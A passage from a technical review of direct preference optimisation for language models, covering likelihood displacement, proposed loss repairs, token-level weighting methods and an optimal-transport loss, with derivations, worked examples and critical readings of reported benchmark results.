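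Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that some decline is to be expected. The average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

which is zero at the start and negative after any change. This alone doesn't condemn the chosen responses. If a reference model gives good and bad answers equally often and training makes that 90% to 10%, the log-probability of good answers rises by 0.59 and that of bad answers falls by 1.61, so the average falls even though the good answers gain. But developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. Its own responses then resemble the chosen ones, and the average decline falls on them. In the summarisation experiment, both scores fell when training began with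 such fine-tuning, while the chosen responses stayed above zero without it.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the drift penalty. For one prompt, the penalty is a sum over responses of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,t\log t$, where $t$ is the response's current probability divided by its reference probability. The term $t\log t$ is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at 1. This does no harm when the sum covers all responses, because their probabilities must sum to 1 and so cannot all fall together. However, the same DPO loss can also be derived from an optimisation problem whose penalty covers only the responses in the data set. In that problem, lowering the probabilities of those responses towards 37% of their reference values reduces the penalty, and the probability gained by other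 responses adds nothing to it. Any optimal solution leaves each response in the data set with at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data set has at least as high a learned reward. Real training may never reach such an optimum, but the proof shows that the DPO loss does not enforce the drift penalty over all responses from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it.

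In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To rule out complicated causes, they trained three models of one to eight billion parameters on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and took a one-token response.

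Displacement occurred in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" took its place. Models without prior fine-tuning on the chosen responses behaved similarly, so this fine-tuning can contribute to displacement but isn't necessary for it.

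Their explanation rests on the last step of the network. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by comparing that state with a vector for the token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If these vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, this is a step in the positive direction, which raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the other two. If "No" starts at 90% and the others at 5% each, a step of size 2 leaves "No" at 25% and "Yes" at 75%. The loss still improves, because it measures only the odds of "No" over "Never", which have risen from 18 to 133.

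### Why nearly identical solutions are exposed

For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $h^c_k$ and $h^r_k$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^c_k,\ \sum_k h^r_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^c_k\Big\|^2.$$

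A pair of almost identical solutions has a CHES score near zero. Clearly different solutions of similar length score below zero, and a pair can score above zero if the rejected response is much longer than the chosen one. The theory predicts more displacement at higher scores. To test this, the researchers divided UltraFeedback, a data set of general instructions, into groups of 512 pairs by CHES score and trained on each group separately. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely.

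Solutions to a mathematics problem are often alike in this sense. Suppose two solutions agree for six lines, one makes a slip in line seven, and both continue in much the same words. DPO treats the parts differently:

1. In the first six lines, the tokens and everything before them are identical. Their log-ratios are equal and cancel, so the pair teaches the model nothing about these lines. Step-DPO, a method that compares single reasoning steps, makes deliberate use of such shared openings.
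2. At the slip, the pair pushes the correct token up and the wrong one down, as intended.
3. After the slip, the same tokens often follow in both solutions, from nearly the same hidden states. The chosen solution pushes them up and the rejected one pushes them down.

In the last part, the stronger push determines whether a token's probability rises or falls. An update changes a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so it moves a confident prediction very little. If the model gives a token 0.99 in the correct solution and 0.90 after the slip, the upward push is 0.01 and the downward push is 0.10. Because the hidden states are so similar, the net effect lowers the token's probability in both solutions, so even error-free lines in the correct solution can become less probable.

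*DPO-Shift* (2025) likewise names similarity between the chosen and rejected responses as an important cause of displacement, and found that the average log-probability of both fell over its test set. Earlier work had blamed low edit distance, meaning that few changes in wording turn one response into the other, but edit distance did not predict displacement in the UltraFeedback experiment. That experiment used general instructions, where near-copies are presumably rare, so whether similar wording leads to displacement in mathematics is less certain than the mechanism suggests.

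*ChainPrune* (2026), which studies how to remove redundant steps from long reasoning, used preference training to favour short solutions over long ones. Pairs with a short chosen solution and a long rejected one tend to have the highest CHES scores. In one of the paper's pairs, both solutions to an equation apply the same transformations, from rewriting the powers of 9 to solving a quadratic. Reasoning performance declined after training with either DPO or SimPO, a variant without a reference model. *ChainPrune* attributes the decline to the tendency of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions to rise and fall together.

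The damage can also affect a model's values. Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although refusing was the only goal. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the decline. Adding a supervised term on the chosen responses also prevented it, but increased refusals less than filtering did.

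### Repairs, and how they held up

In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) sort DPO variants by what they change, including the data, the constraint on drift and the training process. Filtering by CHES score changes the data. Two fixes from 2024 change the loss so that it penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty inside the loss whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

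$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\lambda\max\big(0,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\Big)$$

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead added supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solution, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

They tested this with Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). For each GSM8K problem, the model wrote 30 solutions. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, up to ten pairs per problem, without checking the steps in between. The model trained on these pairs then wrote the next round's solutions. There were four rounds for GSM8K and three for each of the other benchmarks.

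| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with supervised term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with supervised term, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Adding the supervised term to DPO raised GSM8K accuracy by 11.3 percentage points in the first round. Supervised training alone reached only 65.2%, and doing it before DPO didn't help either, so the gain can't come from supervised training alone. Later rounds added another 8.5 points. Part of that came from fresh solutions rather than more data, since doubling the pairs in one round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%.

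Displacement only partly explains these results. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the extra term. On MATH, their log-probability rose slightly under plain DPO, but DPO still erased the benefit of the supervised training before it. On ARC-Challenge, it also rose only slightly, and plain DPO did better than supervised training. A rising log-probability therefore doesn't guarantee better reasoning. The absolute scores are only of historical interest, since GPT-4 had already reached 92.0% on GSM8K when the paper appeared.

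Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, compared both repairs with one of their own, Bounded-DPO. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities, so that pushing the rejected response towards zero brings only a limited benefit. Applied to the earlier example, in which the chosen response falls to −14 and the rejected one to −20, the four losses give:

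| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| DPO with supervised term, $\alpha=1$, chosen response of 20 tokens | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| DPO with supervised term, $\alpha=1$, chosen response of 100 tokens | 0.79 | 0.65 |

DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO both penalise the decline. The supervised term penalises it only for the short response, because dividing the term by length weakens it for long responses.

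Cho and colleagues raise the opposite objection to the supervised term. They calculate that, at the common settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, its push on the chosen response is at least ten times as strong as DPO's, so the model may drift far from the reference. But their formula omits the division by length in the loss that Pang and colleagues used. Dividing by length reduces the supervised push on a 200-token solution to 0.005, while DPO's initial push is 0.05, so the preference term is ten times stronger at the start. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Pang and colleagues' loss, at least until DPO's push has faded.

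Cho and colleagues tested reasoning by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a public set of reasoning pairs. On GSM8K, Bounded-DPO scored 29.95%, DPO-Positive 29.04%, plain DPO 27.45% and DPO with the supervised term 26.91%. Each result comes from a single run. With 1,319 test problems, sampling error alone is about 1.2 points per score, so even the lead of Bounded-DPO over plain DPO could be chance. But the large advantage of the supervised term in the 2024 experiment did not reappear. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the size of the model and the source of the pairs, since the larger model in the 2024 experiment had written its own. Pang and colleagues had warned that the term might be unnecessary when the training solutions come from another source. When Cho and colleagues tested instruction following on a 7-billion-parameter model, Bounded-DPO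 was still first at 74.3%, but the supervised term came second at 73.5%, followed by plain DPO at 72.7% and DPO-Positive at 72.5%.

Pipano and colleagues instead fix the drift penalty. Their method, SquaredPO, replaces $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$, so lowering a response's probability below its value under the reference model no longer reduces the penalty. SquaredPO reduced displacement when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, and it performed about as well as DPO on two chat benchmarks. They reported no tests on reasoning.

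All of these changes to the loss act on the total log-probability of a response. If a rejected solution has nine correct lines and one mistake, training pushes down the correct lines as hard as the mistake, except in any opening the two solutions share, where the upward push from the chosen solution cancels the downward one.

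## Does weighting tokens differently improve preference optimisation?

DPO treats all tokens in a response alike, so it makes the good tokens in a rejected response less likely and the poor tokens in a chosen response more likely. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several losses that treat tokens individually, and they report large gains over DPO on safety tests and smaller gains on chat. The evidence for a gain on reasoning comes mainly from one 2026 paper, which ran DPO at only one setting.

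To compare these losses, write $\ell_t$ for a token's log-ratio, so that DPO's score for a response is $\beta\sum_t\ell_t$. The obvious token-level version gives each token a weight:

$$\hat r^{\,w}_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\ell_t$$

If one token has twice the weight of another, training pushes its probability up or down twice as strongly. When the rejected response is a contradictory timetable answer, good weights would be large on "Every" and small on correct lines such as "The 9:15 stops at Elm", so those lines would lose little probability.

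### Four changes to the loss

TDPO (token-level direct preference optimisation) leaves every weight at 1 and changes the penalty for drift. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far the model's whole next-token distribution has moved at each position of a response, and add up the results:

$$D(y)=\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

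$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\alpha\beta\big[D(y_r)-D(y_c)\big]\Big)$$

DPO makes a model drift faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. The final version of the loss therefore treats drift along the chosen response, $D(y_c)$, as a constant during training, so the new term restrains drift only along the rejected response.

With $\alpha=1$, the term also acts as a baseline for each token. In the earlier shift from 50–50 to 90–10, the log-ratios of 0.59 and −1.61 average −0.51 under the reference model, and subtracting this average gives 1.10 and −1.10. Subtracting the baseline shows whether a token gained more than its alternatives, but it adds no separate information about which token is better.

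TIS-DPO does estimate such a judgement. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, use two extra models, $\pi^+$ with a leaning towards good responses and $\pi^-$ with a leaning towards bad ones, and set

$$w_t=\exp\Big(\pm\,\text{clip}\big(\log\tfrac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\big)\Big),$$

with a plus sign for chosen responses and a minus sign for rejected ones. Here "clip" replaces values outside the range with its nearest end. The exponential comes from importance sampling, a way of reweighting data from one distribution to stand in for another. The imagined target is a data set in which the next token always has the same expected reward, so that treating all tokens equally would be right. The loss also includes a weighted version of TDPO's drift term.

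Liu and colleagues tried three ways to obtain the two models:

- prompting the original model to be a harmless or a harmful assistant;
- supervised fine-tuning of one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones;
- DPO training of one copy on the pairs as they are and another on the pairs with the labels swapped.

The clipping limits allow larger token weights in chosen responses (0.61 to 4.48) than in rejected ones (0.22 to 1.65). Besides emphasising particular tokens, the method can therefore push chosen responses up harder than it pushes rejected ones down. This imbalance might by itself counteract the fall in chosen probabilities that DPO often causes.

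TGDPO takes its token signal from an ordinary DPO run. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train a model with DPO, read off its token rewards $\hat r_t=\beta\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and then train again with

$$w_t=1+\alpha\hat r_t\ \text{(chosen)},\qquad w_t=1-\alpha\hat r_t\ \text{(rejected)}.$$

They claim that this would gradually lower the probability of a poor token in a chosen response. But their derivation requires positive weights, so the loss still raises that token's probability, only less strongly. The same is true of TIS-DPO.

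The derivation of TGDPO also drops a term that depends on the prompt and the two responses but not on the policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that dropping it doesn't change which of two policies fits a given pair better, but it does matter when people disagree about the pair. If 70% of them prefer one response, the score difference including the term should be 0.85. Training instead brings the difference without the term to 0.85, which is wrong unless the term is zero. So TGDPO is better understood as a practical reweighting of DPO than as an exact solution.

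Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, model a preference at every position instead. Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), assumes that the chosen response's token at position $t$ beats the rejected response's token at the same position with probability $\sigma(m_t)$, where

$$m_t=\beta\big(\ell^{\,c}_t-\ell^{\,r}_t\big)-b_t.$$

The correction $b_t$ allows for the fact that the two tokens follow different text. One variant, TBPO-Q, estimates it with a small added network, while TBPO-A estimates it from drift of the kind that TDPO measures. Training then matches the model's odds at each position to the odds in the preference data. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a family of measures that includes DPO's logistic loss as a special case. At the settings Nguyen and colleagues used, the loss for a pair works out as

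$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{-m_t}-m_t-1}{4},$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response.

This loss distinguishes between tokens less than one might expect. Differentiating it gives a push of $(1+e^{-m_t})/4$ at each position, before the division by $T$. The push is 0.50 at the start. With $\beta=0.1$ and no correction, it is still 0.41 at a position where the chosen token has become ten times more likely and the rejected token ten times less likely. Apart from the correction, TBPO thus differs from DPO mainly in three other ways:

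- It averages over positions, so long pairs count no more than short ones.
- It ignores every token beyond the length of the shorter response. If the chosen solution is the longer one, its last lines, perhaps including the answer, get no direct training.
- Its push never falls below 0.25, whereas DPO's fades towards zero once the model ranks a pair correctly.

The preference model behind TBPO is also inconsistent for complete responses. It multiplies the probabilities of winning at each position to get the probability that the whole response wins. With two positions at 50% each, the chosen and rejected responses each win 25% of the time, which leaves half the probability unassigned.

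### Can a token's weight reflect the whole response?

Weighting each token by its identity alone could not train a model to be consistent, because a word like "every" would have the same weight whether or not the answer contradicted itself.

If the weight also depends on the preceding text, an estimator could give a high weight to the words in line 5 of the timetable answer that complete the contradiction with line 1. It could also mark "Every" as risky at the start, if it had learned from labelled responses how often such openings go wrong. But it couldn't tell whether this answer is one of the 20% that begin "Every train" and turn out well, because that would require reading the finished response before weighting the first word.

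None of the four methods works that way, because their token signals depend only on the token and the text before it. They differ in how the signal relates to judgements of complete responses:

- In TIS-DPO with trained models and in TGDPO, the estimator learned from complete responses that someone had labelled. Its weights can therefore reflect what usually follows a token.
- In TIS-DPO with prompted models, the estimator had no such training on the preference data and relies on what the original model associates with harmless or harmful assistants.
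- TDPO has no separate estimate of token quality. The label on the complete response enters only through the comparison of the two totals.
- TBPO applies the label of the complete response at every position, so even a false premise in a chosen response counts as a winning token.

An estimator of token weights can work from only the preceding text, as optimal next-token probabilities do, provided it has learned to predict the right consequences. The best-performing version of TIS-DPO and the practical version of TGDPO both take their weights from models trained with DPO, and Razin, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of such models rely on superficial token-level cues. If DPO has assigned a low reward to the wrong word, these methods may reinforce the error. Liu and colleagues illustrate their weights with answers to requests such as how to use hacked customer data. Safety-related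 words have high weights in the good answer, as do words that promote dangerous acts in the bad one. Such words are easy to recognise on their own, so the examples don't show that the method would identify a premise that causes an error four lines later.

The derivations of TDPO and TBPO are also limited because they define a token's value as the average reward when the reference model writes the rest of the response, not as the soft value that defines the optimal policy for whole responses. In the earlier two-token example, a policy that is optimal by their definition would leave the first choice at 50–50. The "token-wise optimal policy" in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem is therefore a weaker target than DPO's, because it doesn't account for the better choices the trained model will make later.

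Some tasks hardly need an estimate of credit. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains models to extract information from text into JSON, a format of labelled fields, where a few tokens determine whether a record is correct. Each preference pair sets a correct output against a copy with a plausible error, such as a wrong label, a missing record or a false link. Experts supplied 40% of the pairs, and the rest imitate errors that the model made on held-out data after supervised fine-tuning. Fodeh and colleagues argue that DPO wastes much of its training signal on brackets and field names. As with nearly identical solutions, this applies only after the first difference between the two outputs.

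TAB-PO adds a supervised term for tokens in the correct output to which the model gives low probability. On SciERC, a data set for extracting entities and relations, it improved scores for labels and links by 11.59% relative to supervised fine-tuning, and Fodeh and colleagues report that it beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison. They built the errors in the incorrect outputs themselves, so they knew where each one was, but pairs of ordinary arguments rarely come with their errors marked.

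### Results on safety, chat and summarisation

The table compares each method with DPO in its own paper. The figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Method | Model and training data | Test | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic HH | agreement with chosen test responses | 59.4 | 67.3 |
| TIS-DPO | LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | safe responses | 74.4 | 96.7 |
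| TIS-DPO | LLaMA2-7B, Anthropic HH | safe responses | 56.7 | 92.6 |
| TGDPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval 2, wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| TGDPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback prompts | Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| TBPO-A | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Anthropic HH, wins against the preferred response | 87.5 | 96.0 |

The TDPO result is now of historical interest. Zeng and colleagues tested small models on film reviews and dialogue, mainly aiming to keep responses varied during preference training. Response entropy, a measure of variety, rose from 3.2 under DPO to 4.9 under TDPO. They also reported a better trade-off between reward and drift with GPT-2 Large.

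TIS-DPO's safety gains are far larger than the others. Liu and colleagues sent harmful requests to the models and had a separate model, Llama Guard, judge the replies. Helpfulness on ordinary requests also rose, from 7.9 to 8.0 after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, so blanket refusal doesn't explain the safety gains. Setting every weight to 1 reduced the share of safe responses to 74.9%, about the same as DPO's, which suggests the weights matter.

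Their other control is less informative. With random weights, only 21% of responses were safe, but those weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. If the weights were drawn uniformly, a quarter of the tokens had negative weights, so training pushed them in the wrong direction. A better control would shuffle the estimated weights among the tokens of each response. That would preserve the stronger overall push on chosen responses and show whether it matters which tokens have the high weights.

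The share of safe responses depended heavily on the source of the weights. It was 75.9% when the weights came from prompted models, 89.6% when they came from models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and 96.7% when they came from DPO-trained models. In summarisation, GPT-4 preferred summaries from a 6-billion-parameter model trained with TIS-DPO to those from the baselines at all sampling temperatures. The score of the chosen summaries rose during TIS-DPO training but fell under DPO. However, the plotted TIS-DPO score includes the weights, so it can rise even if the total log-probability of the summary falls.

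TGDPO is the most useful test of whether a gain survives tuning, because Zhu and colleagues report DPO at two values of $\beta$:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 34.8 | 26.7 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 41.7 | 30.4 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 | 34.3 |

TGDPO beat DPO's weaker run by 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.6 points on Arena-Hard. Lowering $\beta$ for DPO reduced those leads to 2.2 and 3.9 points. TGDPO also beat DPO on both tests in the other three settings, which used smaller models or different labels. On MT-Bench, it lost to DPO in one of the four settings, with a win rate of 45.0% against 46.3%.

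It is unclear whether the token weights caused the remaining gain. The best run used $\alpha=0.5$ and took its token rewards from the DPO model with $\beta=0.01$. Under the published formula, a token that DPO had made a hundred times more likely would have a weight of only 1.02 in a chosen response. Zhu and colleagues report that TGDPO's loss falls much faster than DPO's, and that a larger $\alpha$ makes it fall faster still. Weights so close to 1 could hardly cause either effect. Probably either the runs also differed in some other setting, or the code scales the token rewards differently from the formula.

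### Results on reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues provide the only direct comparison on reasoning benchmarks, which includes the two older methods. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback and tested them on GSM8K and ARC. The last row shows TBPO without the correction $b_t$, a variant they tested only on Llama 3.

| Training | GSM8K, Mistral | GSM8K, Llama 3 | ARC, Mistral | ARC, Llama 3 |
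|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 18.5% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| DPO | 34.9% | 74.2% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| TDPO | 28.7% | 75.1% | 61.5% | 59.0% |
| TIS-DPO | 34.4% | 75.1% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| TBPO-Q | 39.3% | 78.9% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| TBPO-A | 39.0% | 79.2% | 59.5% | 64.1% |
| TBPO, no correction | – | 76.2% | – | 61.4% |

TDPO and TIS-DPO show no reliable advantage over DPO in mathematics. On Llama 3 they score less than a point above DPO, within sampling error, and on Mistral TDPO scores six points below it. TIS-DPO's success in safety training did not carry over to GSM8K, although Nguyen and colleagues trained it on general instructions, which give its estimator few examples of mathematical errors.

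TBPO scores 4 to 5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K with both Llama 3 and Mistral. Each score has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test problems. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. On ARC, TBPO leads DPO by 8 points with Llama 3 but by almost nothing with Mistral, for which TDPO scored highest.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gains to better early decisions, since a wrong first step often spoils a solution. They support this with two GSM8K problems. In one, a baseline model misreads a fraction at the start and never corrects the error, while TBPO's model sets up the right equation. In the other, both models are right, but TBPO's solution is shorter. Two selected examples can't establish the cause. Removing the correction lowered the GSM8K score by 3 points, leaving a lead of 2 points over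 DPO. Because the push is nearly uniform, this remaining lead could come from the averaging or the cut-off at the shorter length. Adding those two changes to ordinary DPO would help to separate the explanations.

Swapping the labels of 10% of the training pairs lowered TBPO-Q's score on GSM8K with Llama 3 from 78.9% to 74.6%, roughly level with DPO on clean labels. The other methods weren't trained on the swapped labels, so the test doesn't show whether label errors hurt TBPO less than DPO.

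The biggest doubt is whether the DPO baseline was well tuned. Nguyen and colleagues ran DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO at $\beta=0.1$, the value at which DPO did worse in Zhu and colleagues' chat experiment with another version of Llama 3. DPO may have underperformed here too. In the dialogue test on Anthropic HH, its replies beat the reference replies 86.2% of the time according to one of the two judging models, compared with 91.5% for supervised fine-tuning alone. The best $\beta$ for chat may not be the best for mathematics, so these results don't show that tuning would remove TBPO's lead on GSM8K.

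Such tuning would be practical, since DPO can be run at three values of $\beta$ in the time TIS-DPO takes to run once. On the same hardware, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes, TBPO-A 2 hours 38 minutes and TIS-DPO 5 hours 40 minutes. TIS-DPO took longest because it has to train its two extra models first.

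## Does an optimal-transport loss capture global structure?

The losses in the previous section adjust or weight tokens one at a time. In *PLOT*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that token-level methods neglect the global distribution and the semantic relationships between tokens. They add a loss based on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, and report gains on human values and on logic and problem solving. Their loss is global in that it compares the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary at once, but it does not measure how the parts of a response fit together. The gains in refusing harmful requests are consistent, while those in mathematics are within sampling error.

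### The cheapest way to move probability

Picture a distribution over tokens as piles of earth, one per token. To turn distribution $Q$ into distribution $P$, a transport plan moves an amount $\gamma_{ij}$ from token $i$ to token $j$ at a cost of $c_{ij}$ per unit. The plan must use up every pile in $Q$ and build every pile in $P$:

$$W(Q,P)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\gamma_{ij}=Q_i,\quad\sum_i\gamma_{ij}=P_j$$

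If the costs are distances, this minimum is the Wasserstein distance. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its appeal with a vocabulary of four words: cat, kitten, dog and table. Shown a picture of a small cat, the reference model answers "cat", one trained model answers "kitten" and another answers "table". The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares each word's probabilities separately, so it can't show that "kitten" is the smaller change. If moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" has a cost of 1 and moving it to "table" has a cost of 10, the Wasserstein distances would be about 1 and 10.

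Finding the best plan for a large vocabulary is usually expensive. It becomes easy if every token has a position $x_i$ on a line, because the amount that must cross each gap between neighbours is the difference between two running totals. With the tokens sorted by position and $F$ standing for the running total,

$$W_1(Q,P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big|F_Q(x_i)-F_P(x_i)\big|\,(x_{i+1}-x_i).$$

### PLOT's loss, step by step

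PLOT uses this one-dimensional version:

1. Count how often each token appears in all the chosen responses of a data set and in all the rejected ones. Convert the counts to frequencies and subtract, which gives a difference $d_i$ for each token. This step comes from an earlier method with the same lead author, which Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, describe.
2. Subtract the lowest difference from all of them, so that none is negative, and rescale them to sum to 1. The result is the target distribution.
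3. Place each token on a line according to the length of its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
4. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the model's output distribution and the target.
5. Multiply this distance by 8 and add it to the loss of an existing method, such as DPO.

Here is the calculation for an invented vocabulary of four tokens, sorted by embedding length:

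| Token | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Target | Model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| sure | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| can't | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| help | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The lowest difference is −0.2, so step 2 adds 0.2 to each entry and divides by the new total of 0.8. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for the model and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the target. Multiplying their differences by the gaps in length gives

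$$0.05\times0.2+0.45\times0.1+0.05\times0.3=0.07.$$

The optimal plan moves all of the 0.5 probability on "sure", with 0.40 going to "can't" and 0.05 each to "the" and "help". Adding this loss therefore pushes the model toward "can't" and away from "sure".

### What the target leaves out

Suppose the chosen response is "if rain then wet" and the rejected one is "if wet then rain". Both contain the same four words once each, so every difference is zero and the pair contributes nothing to the target. In a data set of only such pairs, step 2 would divide zero by zero. In the timetable example, changing "Every" to "Almost every" would register only as an extra "Almost". The target would then favour "Almost" in every answer, including those where the rule has no exceptions.

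The target is also the same for every prompt and every position in a response. Zhu, Bai and colleagues don't specify whether they compute the distance at each position or for the average over a response, but neither choice would capture word order. A model trained with DPO and PLOT can still learn word order, but only from the DPO term. Other transport losses take the preceding text into account. *EMO* (2023) compares a model's next-token distribution with the data distribution after the same preceding tokens, and Na and colleagues compare it with the reference model's prediction at the same point in the text.

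The cost in step 3 discards most of what an embedding represents. The embeddings (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have length 5, so the cost of moving probability between them is zero. In the four-token example, "sure" and "can't" are the closest pair on the line, although they begin opposite replies. A difference in length is a poor measure of a difference in meaning, although Zhu, Bai and colleagues say that their cost matrix captures rich semantic information.

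There is a further problem with large vocabularies. Because the differences $d_i$ sum to zero, step 2 works out as

$$P_i=\frac1n\Big(1+\frac{d_i}{|d_{\min}|}\Big),$$

where $n$ is the size of the vocabulary and $d_{\min}$ is the lowest difference. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens, and most of them are rare in both kinds of response, so their targets are all close to $1/n$. If $d_{\min}$ is a tenth of a percentage point, the target differs from a perfectly even spread by less than 1% of the total probability. By the published formula, the loss thus mostly asks the model to spread its probability over the vocabulary, and the preferences make only a small correction. This sits badly with the claim that PLOT preserves the model's original distribution, unless the code differs from the formula.

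### The gains on reasoning and helpfulness

For each preference, Zhu, Bai and colleagues drew one random sample of 4,000 pairs and trained on it for a single pass. The logic data came from a public preference set, and the helpfulness data came from Anthropic HH with added ChatGPT responses. Outside the harmlessness tests, they trained only Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and compared PLOT only with DPO at its default settings.

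| Test | Before training | DPO | DPO with PLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.49% | 67.52% | 68.36% |
| MATH | 43.89% | 47.68% | 48.28% |
| MT-Bench, reasoning | 3.80 | 4.05 | 4.50 |
| MT-Bench, coding | 5.45 | 5.95 | 6.35 |
| MT-Bench, STEM | 6.50 | 7.45 | 8.25 |
| MT-Bench, "Humanity" | 7.80 | 8.65 | 9.15 |
| Helpfulness, reward model | 65.53 | 70.63 | 72.14 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 rating | 5.51 | 7.87 | 8.74 |

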